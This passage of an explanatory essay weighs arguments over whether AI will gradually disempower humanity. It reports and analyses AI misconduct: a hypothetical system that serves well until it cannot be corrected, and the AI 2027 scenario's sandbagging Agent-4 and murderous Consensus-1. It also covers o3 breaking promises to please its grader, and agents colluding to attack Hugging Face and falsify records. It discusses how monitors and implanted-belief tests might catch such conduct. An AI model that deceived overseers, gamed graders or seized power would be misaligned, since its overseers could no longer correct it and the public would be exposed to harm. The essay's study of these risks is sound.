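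States still have strong reasons to replace people. Machines would run an office more cheaply and a war more quickly, and no government wants its rival to automate first. Politicians would come to rely on AI advisers too, until some did little more than pass on the advice. Duvenaud does not think this is necessarily bad at first, since politicians already depend on human advisers, and those with better ones may represent their voters better. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, voters who fear for their jobs will then elect candidates who promise to keep people in charge, but those candidates will find no practical way to slow automation without weakening the country. Frustrated voters will then try another party. That would be relative disempowerment, with elections still free and living standards still rising.

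Duvenaud's argument for absolute disempowerment begins with protest. If 30% or 40% of people have no work and live on a state income, politics becomes their only way to get ahead, and they have plenty of time for it. When the total sum is fixed, each group can gain only at another's expense, so it has a motive to argue that others deserve less. Governments now tolerate a good deal of disruption because most protesters have to go back to work and because an economy that relies on workers has to let them move freely. He thinks a state with neither reason to tolerate disruption would restrict protest and movement to survive.

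Wiblin noticed a tension here, since people lose their political power because they have become so good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. But effective protesters might also persuade the government to give everybody a larger income, as Duvenaud concedes, and then they would not be competing for a fixed sum. Oil-rich rentier states provide most of the evidence on how often states that have little need of their citizens have treated them well.

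### Why one system may not repair another

People normally use one system to correct another. Governments regulate companies, public opinion restrains governments, and people with their own money can pay for newspapers and campaigns. Keeping just one of these systems in human hands might therefore seem enough to correct the others.

Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution to show the difficulty. If wages disappear, pensions like Moravec's would solve the economic problem, but only by shifting the whole burden onto the state. People's ability to buy things, which used to give them influence independent of the government, would then depend on the government's goodwill. They would be relying on the state to protect them when it no longer needed them. The state would depend instead on the companies for its revenue, and the companies could spend some of their wealth on lobbying and on shaping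 what voters believe.

All three systems would lose their need for people at around the same time and for the same reason, so each could do little to make up for the failure of another. But corrections could also spread between them. A public that cared strongly about keeping people in charge, for example, could vote for taxes and limits that protected both the economy and the state. The paper shows that failures could spread, but not that they would spread faster than corrections.

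Any correction has to come before the machines can block it. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves and would have no alternative to it. The system could stop them from undoing the change, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be a machine that did not want to go back.

### Comfort first, scarcity later

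Duvenaud expects the early period to look very good for the average person. Almost every product and service becomes cheaper, and most get better. People have lost much of their influence, but nothing is pressing them to give up more, and they enjoy their luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. This could last a long time. The frightening phase comes when the economy has doubled so often that some basic resource runs short. He is not sure which one, but suggests land or power.

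People could get richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If total output grows by 15% a year, which is within the range Amodei thinks possible, and people's incomes grow by 2%, they will earn almost 50% more after twenty years. But the economy will be sixteen times its former size, and their share of it will have fallen by more than nine-tenths. If the price of land has risen in line with the economy, their incomes will buy less than a tenth as much land as before, so they may not be able to afford a home even though they can buy any gadget they like.

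Shortages of this kind also arrive with little warning. If machines use 1% of the available land and double their use every five years, they will use 32% after 25 years and all of it about eight years later. For most of that time, people would still see plenty of open country.

Duvenaud pictures a family in the later phase, living quietly on one acre. The rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds that seem more deserving. He compares this pressure to property taxes, which already push older people out of large houses and make room for younger families.

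Wiblin objected that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so machines could leave it to people and lose very little, and surely somebody would have made such an agreement by then. Duvenaud asked who would make it, and compared the situation to a city growing toward a jungle. A single city government can fence off some forest for the monkeys, but if the city grows house by house, each new family on the edge wants the next plot, and the last plot is worth a great deal to the family beside it. The outcome therefore depends on whether anyone can make a promise that binds all the machines and their owners. A slow shortage might still leave people enough to survive, so the claim that it would lead to extinction needs a separate argument.

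Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" only means slower than a sudden takeover, and that the whole process might be over within a few years. A short first phase would give people less time both to enjoy the benefits and to notice what they were losing.

### The disputed premises

Slavery counts against Duvenaud's claim that life can only get so bad for people who are needed. Plantation owners needed slaves' labor and treated them with great cruelty. His fuller argument, that states freed people because free people produced more, is consistent with this, but it makes the protection much narrower, since being needed then helps only if force is a poor way to get the work done. Modern states also look after many people who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have votes, savings and working children, all of which come from an economy that still runs on human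 labor. That may be right, but their second claim, though plausible, remains largely untested.

Laws can also restrain competition. Many countries limit truck drivers' hours at the wheel, although any company that ignored the limit could undercut the rest. The limit survives because it applies to every company on the same roads and inspectors can enforce it. A similar law could require trucking companies to keep human dispatchers. Such rules are much harder to keep between countries, since a government that gave up a military or economic advantage would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the selection he fears. Duvenaud thinks the only stable good outcomes probably involve such coordination, but he worries that a badly designed world authority would lock people into a bad arrangement. He expects machines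 to make coordination easier while also reducing human influence, and he thinks much depends on which happens first.

Faithful AI advisers might also warn people in time. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it may not be enough. People can foresee a disaster and still fail to act together, as he thinks they did before the First World War. Governments also may not let citizens have advisers that are fully on their side. A state that sensibly forbids AI to help with bombs might later forbid it to help organize an effective protest, while keeping unrestricted systems for itself.

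In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation of social media users, while people who had lost the power to undo such harms would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow phase "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year later. He had concentrated on that phase because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome. The exchange casts more doubt on a long decline than on the warning that dependence on machines ends badly.

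The hardest question for Kulveit and colleagues is who would bid against people for the land. If every machine faithfully serves a human owner, the machines' profits belong to people, and a company that outbids a family for its land is spending another person's money. This could produce extreme inequality, but humanity as a whole would still own everything. For people in general to lose, machines or companies must start spending for themselves. That might happen because the law grants machines rights, or because owners no longer understand what they own and stop giving real instructions. Duvenaud thinks it unlikely that the most productive and charismatic beings in the world would stay without property forever. He also admits that this is "one of the fuzzier parts" of the story, and that people might go on collecting a small rent indefinitely. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving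 while institutions slowly weaken, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* disputes on sociological grounds.

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This is his personal judgment, and the definition is broad enough to include a sudden takeover. He thinks a purely gradual route is less likely than one that starts gradually and ends suddenly. He expects machines to end up doing much of the fighting and citizens to have little connection with the state. Then either the machines' alignment fails or somebody quickly seizes power, in a country with too few human soldiers left to refuse orders.

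## The case that machines would serve well only until they held power

Kulveit and colleagues allow the machines to be perfectly faithful. A different argument drops that assumption and starts with a machine that serves people well because good service gets it used, copied and promoted. People come to trust it with more. Eventually it controls so much that nobody could correct it or switch it off, and it no longer has that reason to serve them.

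This argument requires at least some machines to pursue an end of their own, in the modest sense that they would switch to other means if circumstances changed. A handover could happen without any such machine. The trucking company's system, for example, did what its owner asked from the first day to the last. A handover also has no particular day on which people lose control, but if this argument is right, the machines' conduct will change at about the time when people can no longer undo the change. The two arguments are compatible, because a handover is one way the machines could gain power.

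### Why a good record is weak evidence

Companies train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning. A system attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Suppose this process can produce two kinds of hospital budget system: one that aims at the patients' health, and one that aims at something else, such as control of a larger budget, and divides the money well only because the board would otherwise replace it. As long as the board is watching, both produce the same budgets and earn the same scores, so the scores give no basis for favoring the first.

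How much the board can learn from the system's record depends on how often the second kind would slip under supervision. Suppose the board starts with a 10% suspicion that it has bought the second kind, then sees a thousand nights without a fault. If the second kind never slips under supervision, the suspicion should stay at 10%, however long the record grows. If it slips on one night in a thousand, it had a 37% chance of getting through them all without a fault, and the suspicion should fall to about 4%. A good record is therefore stronger evidence against a careless impostor than a careful one, and a more capable system would presumably be more careful.

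If the board catches the system in a lie and has the makers retrain it, the lying may stop because the system has become honest, or because it has become better at judging what the board can check. The board wouldn't know which. Voters have much the same trouble with politicians, and deal with it mainly by keeping the power to remove them.

The board can't judge how common the second kind of system is from good conduct under supervision. That kind may be rare, but to find out, the board would need to know what training tends to produce.

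### Christiano's influence-seekers

Christiano described how this could happen in the second half of *What failure looks like*, which he called "going out with a bang". He worried about patterns that tend to expand their own influence, and gave organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as examples. By influence he meant power over what happens, including resources and sheer numbers. Once such patterns exist, their influence grows unless something competes with or suppresses them.

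Training searches through a vast range of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Once systems understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence would also score well, because a system in training gains influence by scoring well. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They might be common, because influence is useful for many goals, while the goal the makers intend is a narrow target. But training changes successful systems gradually, and might instill roughly the right goal while they are still too simple to seek influence competently. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

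Machines that seek influence would be hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Suppressing influence-seekers requires seeing through them, and once machines can outthink people, only other machines produced by the same kind of training could do that.

At first, influence-seekers would make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly; an automated company might disappear with the money, for example. People would fix these failures, but Christiano warned that if they stopped every small one, they might never see a medium-sized failure that persuaded them to pay for a real solution. Meanwhile, society would come to depend on its machines so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. From then on, influence-seekers would have more to gain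 from the aftermath of a disaster than from continued good behavior. A war or a serious cyberattack would set off the first failures, and others would follow. He also described a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and the machines ignore it.

The machines could all change their conduct without conspiring, because the people they used to please could no longer do much to help or harm them. Christiano conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. He argued more broadly that things would probably go badly if training kept producing machines that seek influence and people could not select against them.

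### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues, follows one such system almost month by month. It illustrates how the steps might fit together, but it is not evidence that they will happen. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working out even if it is unlikely.

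In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a system, Agent-4, mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. The honesty training works where graders can check the answers. Agent-4 ends up driven to do AI research and to grow, and it treats honesty as a constraint, the way a profit-minded executive treats regulations. In September 2027, Agent-3, an older system that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

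The scenario splits into two endings at this vote. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 rather than the company. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it gives officials excellent advice instead. In 2028 the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and the government looks after people who lose their jobs so well that they are happy to be replaced. People laugh at the researchers who had predicted disaster. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace treaty between their countries. The treaty is really a bargain between the two systems, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both. Poverty ends, and most people live on a luxurious basic income.

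People trust Consensus-1 more with each week that it does not betray them. It waits unusually long to turn on them, because the more power it has, the more likely it is to succeed. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of room, and Consensus-1 kills almost everybody with biological weapons.

The abundance in this story is real, but people could not have used it to predict what was coming, because a machine that was faithful to them would have produced the same good years. Other parts of the story are easier to doubt. For it to end as it does, people must carry on after a warning about Agent-4, Agent-4 must build a successor that shares its aims even though its own makers failed to build one that shared theirs, and two rival machines must keep a bargain.

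When the authors published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They pushed their forecast back during 2025 and have since brought it forward again. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from their research group, the AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In its next update, the group shortened its forecasts slightly and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Mowshowitz went further in November in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that METR's measurements at Anthropic put AI research several months ahead of the scenario. All these estimates concern how soon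 machines will be capable of taking over, and have no bearing on whether they would want to.

### Signs of the problem in current systems

In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The three-year forecast is his judgment, but researchers can test the claim about grading.

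Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's model o3 for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They had an AI system write thousands of fake articles, memos and manuals, then trained two copies of o3 on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

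The measure is the difference between two rates of promise-breaking:

gap = (rate when the grader wants the task finished and the leaders want honesty) − (rate when the grader wants honesty and the leaders want the task finished)

A model that ignored both parties would score zero, and one that followed its developers would score below zero. A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 percentage points. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn a high score, and this dependence grew during training. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the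 grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they differed from the one the public used, and the tests covered only coding. The results also don't show why the model follows its grader. It might pursue approval as an end in itself, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A model that pursued approval for its own sake might keep obeying whoever gave out the scores, although it might also try to take over the scoring. The argument depends on the other kind of model, which would have no reason to please graders who could no longer affect it.

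AI agents have also broken rules outside controlled experiments in pursuit of a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked the platform mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that this was outside their assignment, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also tried to falsify records of their actions, and the investigators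 found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read so much material.

The incident weakens the case for Moravec's plan to have machines police one another, since hundreds of agents worked together to deceive the system grading them. It is much weaker evidence that machines want power. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a skeptical essay on predictions of AI catastrophe, finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without any. The incident even counts somewhat against the idea that these agents were biding their time, since a patient deceiver would be unlikely to have attacked a well-known company just to pass a test.

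The best outside judgment of how dangerous such conduct is now comes from METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assessed its own models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their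 review was fairly light and was based only on the company's internal version of the report.

If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that protection will disappear as they become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, although it too judged the risk of catastrophe from them to be low.

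### Better training and monitoring

People who are less worried can reply that companies are catching misconduct while it is still clumsy and can correct it before it becomes dangerous. Christiano gave a similar reason for hope in 2019. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after finding a fourth case, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company also stopped running many tests that give models internet access and began watching some of the others in real time.

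Researchers can also examine a machine's internal activity as well as its conduct. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that does this for Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about grading. A budget system could not pass a reliable monitor of this kind just by producing good budgets. This is the strongest part of the reply, because the argument depends on faithful and unfaithful machines looking alike.

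The record of detection is mixed, though. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the first search missed it and it came to light only in August. METR still wants to know what caused the Hugging Face attack and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Højmark and colleagues warn that when developers train a model to stop some form of misconduct, it may learn only what the grader rewards in that situation and keep its underlying preferences.

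Nobody can safely test how a machine behaves once it holds real power. If the testers can still stop the machine, they are only seeing how it behaves under supervision, and if they can't, they will discover bad behavior too late to stop it. A simulation is informative only if the machine believes it is real, and models already recognize some tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasons that it should side with the users because graders will reward that. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

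Implanting beliefs avoids part of this problem, because there are no suspicious instructions for the model to notice. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the technique could measure other tendencies too. Researchers could, for example, teach one copy of a model that people can still shut it down and another that they no longer can, then compare their behavior. If the copies behaved alike, that would be better evidence of good faith than years of faultless budgets. But the result would apply only to the model tested, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment on each more capable successor, which might be better at recognizing an implanted belief as false.

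## The case that people will stay in charge

The arguments for a bad ending assume that whole societies will keep giving machines more to decide, year after year. A hospital board, for example, loses control of its budget only if it keeps handing more of the decisions to AI. Skeptics have three separate reasons to doubt that societies will do this: people may resist, institutions may adopt AI slowly and keep it under control, and the tasks that machines can't do may hold back the rest of the economy, so that it still needs people.

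### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' thesis and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He says both contain only positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same. For example, when one trucking company automates, its rivals have to do the same. Societies also produce negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction against it. Drivers who lose their jobs might blockade a port or vote for a party that promises to ban driverless trucks.

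He describes five groups of social mechanisms that could redirect a gradual decline:

1. **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about a technology, and a belief can make itself true. If customers think a bank is failing and withdraw their money, it fails. Whether AI really caused a layoff matters less than whom the public blames.
2. **Mobilization.** Beliefs turn into organized action on both sides. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it.
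3. **Path dependence.** Early choices become hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks.
4. **Divergence between countries.** The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and welfare systems, so AI will spread through them at different speeds.
5. **Attachment and reactance.** Some people grow fond of AI companions and will defend them. Others feel that machines restrict their freedom and push back to restore it, which psychologists call reactance.

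Path dependence and attachment could just as easily deepen people's dependence, so the list is mainly a case against a smooth decline and only partly a case that people will win. His evidence for resistance comes from history. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the weavers were.

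Jedlička proposes the concept of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed threshold beyond which AI transforms itself and the world at great speed. A social singularity is a break in society caused by people expecting that threshold, and it could come first. The reaction must be strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments let people use it, and protests or slow regulation alone would not qualify. A forecast of runaway AI could therefore turn out wrong because it alarmed enough people to stop it.

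There are some signs of such a reaction. The writer and activist Eli Pariser attended The Curve, a gathering of AI researchers, executives, politicians and activists. His *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people far outside the industry and that politics was catching up.

The criticism applies more to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues than to Duvenaud's later account. The paper says little about conflict and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would suppress a revolt. In Duvenaud's story, voters rebel, but the candidates they elect find no practical way to slow automation. Both sides can therefore expect resistance and still disagree about whether resistance would work.

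### Opposition that comes too late

The Luddites lost, and Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects. He also concedes that a government that crushes a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. By then people might have much less bargaining power.

Institutions might also lose the ability to object before they see any reason to. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) attributes this to policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slow, hidden dangers. He imagines governments that rely on AI systems at least as capable as people. The systems select information that holds attention, so urgent and emotional problems crowd out larger ones. Each crisis uses up money and analysts'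 time, and the economists who could have warned of long-term dangers leave because crises keep interrupting their work. After some decades, nobody can do that work any more. Parliament still votes on the budget, but the machines keep applying values that people gave them years earlier, and no one has the skill or standing to contest those values.

In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as formal procedures for contesting a machine's decision, only delay this to 25 to 35 years because they depend on the same experts who are disappearing. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and can't show that real ministries would decline at this rate. Policy myopia could even help people at first, because an AI attack on a well-known company is the kind of visible crisis that gets a government's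 attention. But governments could overlook the loss of expertise, because no crisis occurs when the last person who could run a hospital without machines retires.

Sahoo would accept some inefficiency to prevent this. Constitutions would protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term dangers, and people would have to deliberate on some major decisions themselves, even where a machine could decide faster. This is meant to give people practice, as when a hospital plans by hand for one month a year.

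Opposition also has to work across borders. Jedlička's point that countries may diverge counts against a single worldwide slide, because Europe's welfare states might absorb job losses that caused turmoil elsewhere. But a country that restrains AI still has to deal with countries that don't, and he expects rivalry to make common rules difficult.

### Slow adoption and control by institutions

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology too, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor.

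"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of changing how organizations work. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired, trained and managed people. Testing can also be slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely let cars learn from millions of crashes. Much of the knowledge in an organization is also unwritten, so a machine can't learn it by reading.

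Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely. They want to stop those capabilities from turning into power, meaning the ability to change the world. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions to having a person approve every decision, because that person either approves decisions without scrutiny or loses business to a less careful rival. A hospital could, for example, keep its budget system out of the payroll account and block any transfer above a fixed sum. They predict that more and more human jobs will consist of telling machines what people want and overseeing the results.

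They also expect companies that control their AI poorly to lose out in the market. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. They give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly. A gradual handover of control to machines looks more like the social media case than the self-driving one.

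They worry less about international competition than Duvenaud does. If a country adopts AI carelessly, most of the resulting accidents happen at home, so its government has its own reason to be careful. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, which local fear of accidents held back. This is a good argument about accidents, but it doesn't cover military AI, which they explicitly exclude, or a handover in which every machine works as intended.

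They doubt that a machine could cause a catastrophe by taking its instructions too literally, because organizations would first try it on less important decisions, and it would fail there. A machine that behaved well only until it had a chance to do harm would pass such trials, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They also point out that being able to examine a system's internals gives developers an advantage.

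### Fast progress in 2026

Events of the past year have challenged the normal-technology view. In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1939, and mathematicians verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and policymakers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. In his introduction to the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that the world is in the early stages of the singularity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. It adds that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

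None of this refutes a theory about adoption, because mathematicians can check a counterexample without changing how a hospital or a court works. After the disappointing model GPT-5 won some readers over to Narayanan and Kapoor's side, the two warned them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that one product is weak evidence of where AI is heading. The same caution applies to a single success.

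Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their main claim but acknowledged its limits. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore protects jobs better than it protects computer networks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said the transformation would take decades, and he was still defending the view in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology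 Adoption*, agrees that adoption of the technology is thoroughly ordinary, "boring even".

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claims have held up less well. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. The prediction may still hold, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out. But AI could sway an election without persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

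In August, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter carried *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they describe in *At a glance* as early evidence from two case studies. Two months later, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, a test on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

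*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that control is enough without alignment. One weakness in the comparison with electricity is that people had to spend decades redesigning factories for it, while machines that can do an engineer's or a manager's work could do much of the redesign themselves. A new company could also start without an old layout to replace. Laws, trust and construction would still take time.

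Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the coming decades, but they do not claim to know what happens afterward. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Slow adoption would help by giving people more time to keep control, but it would not guarantee that they did.

### The bottleneck argument

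Economists have a reason to expect that people will still be needed even if machines become extremely good at most tasks. Suppose a hip replacement takes ten hours of work, with nine for scans, records and preparation and one that only a surgeon can do. If machines learn to do the nine hours' work a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 1.09 hours, which is about nine times faster than before. Even infinitely fast machines could not make it more than ten times faster, because the surgeon still needs an hour.

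In general, if machines take over a share *a* of the work and do it *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

The surgeon's share of the time has risen from 10% to 92%. If cost follows time, most of the money now goes to the surgeon too. The economist William Baumol noticed a similar effect in the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players as ever, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that once AI does a task, its price falls relative to human labor, and people move to the tasks that remain. This matters for machine rule because people who do indispensable work have bargaining power.

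The argument does not protect every worker. If the hospital's patients want no more operations than before, nine-tenths of the human work disappears. Customers may also avoid the bottleneck, for instance by taking a drug that makes the operation unnecessary. And the list of tasks that need a person may keep getting shorter. Competition pushes companies to hand over even oversight to machines, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep.

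The arithmetic also shows that a warning might come late. If machines do 99% of the work a hundred times faster, the 1% left to a person takes up about half of the total time. That share falls to zero only when machines learn the last task, so people could be well paid until shortly before they were no longer needed.

### Jobs so far

Studies published in 2026 find no general collapse in employment, but they disagree about young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total employee numbers. Statistics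 Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

The three studies cover different countries and measure different things, so they do not directly contradict one another. Together they fit the normal-technology view fairly well and count against predictions of mass unemployment by now.

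The employment figures are much weaker evidence about the long run. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early years of a handover to look prosperous, so healthy figures are consistent with both their thesis and its rivals. The figures also mostly reflect what employers did with older and weaker models. And if the American and French results are right, the missing workers are the ones who would have become the experienced staff of the 2040s. A hospital can keep its headcount steady for years after it stops training people who could take decisions back from machines.

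### Where skeptics and the worried agree

Both sides reject the idea that technology alone decides the outcome, and both think human approval can become a formality. Narayanan and Kapoor consider inequality, mass surveillance, the concentration of power and the decline of democracy more pressing than a machine takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues fear many of the same developments. The two sides disagree about whether the damage could become permanent, which Narayanan and Kapoor think unlikely. They also disagree about the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power further. They would rather make society better able to absorb shocks.

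Narayanan also told his fellow researchers that the political backlash will grow if they accept that AI will do much of their work without setting clear boundaries. That advice assumes that people could give up control by default. Jedlička goes further and allows that people could live at peace with machines smarter than themselves and still lose control permanently, though he thinks a smooth decline is unlikely.

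## The case that replacement by machines could be acceptable

Some people expect machines to take over from humans, and perhaps to outlive them, but deny that this would be a catastrophe. Their critics call them successionists. Evidence that people are losing control does not count against their view, because they already expect machines to replace humans. They would want to know what came after human extinction before calling it an existential catastrophe.

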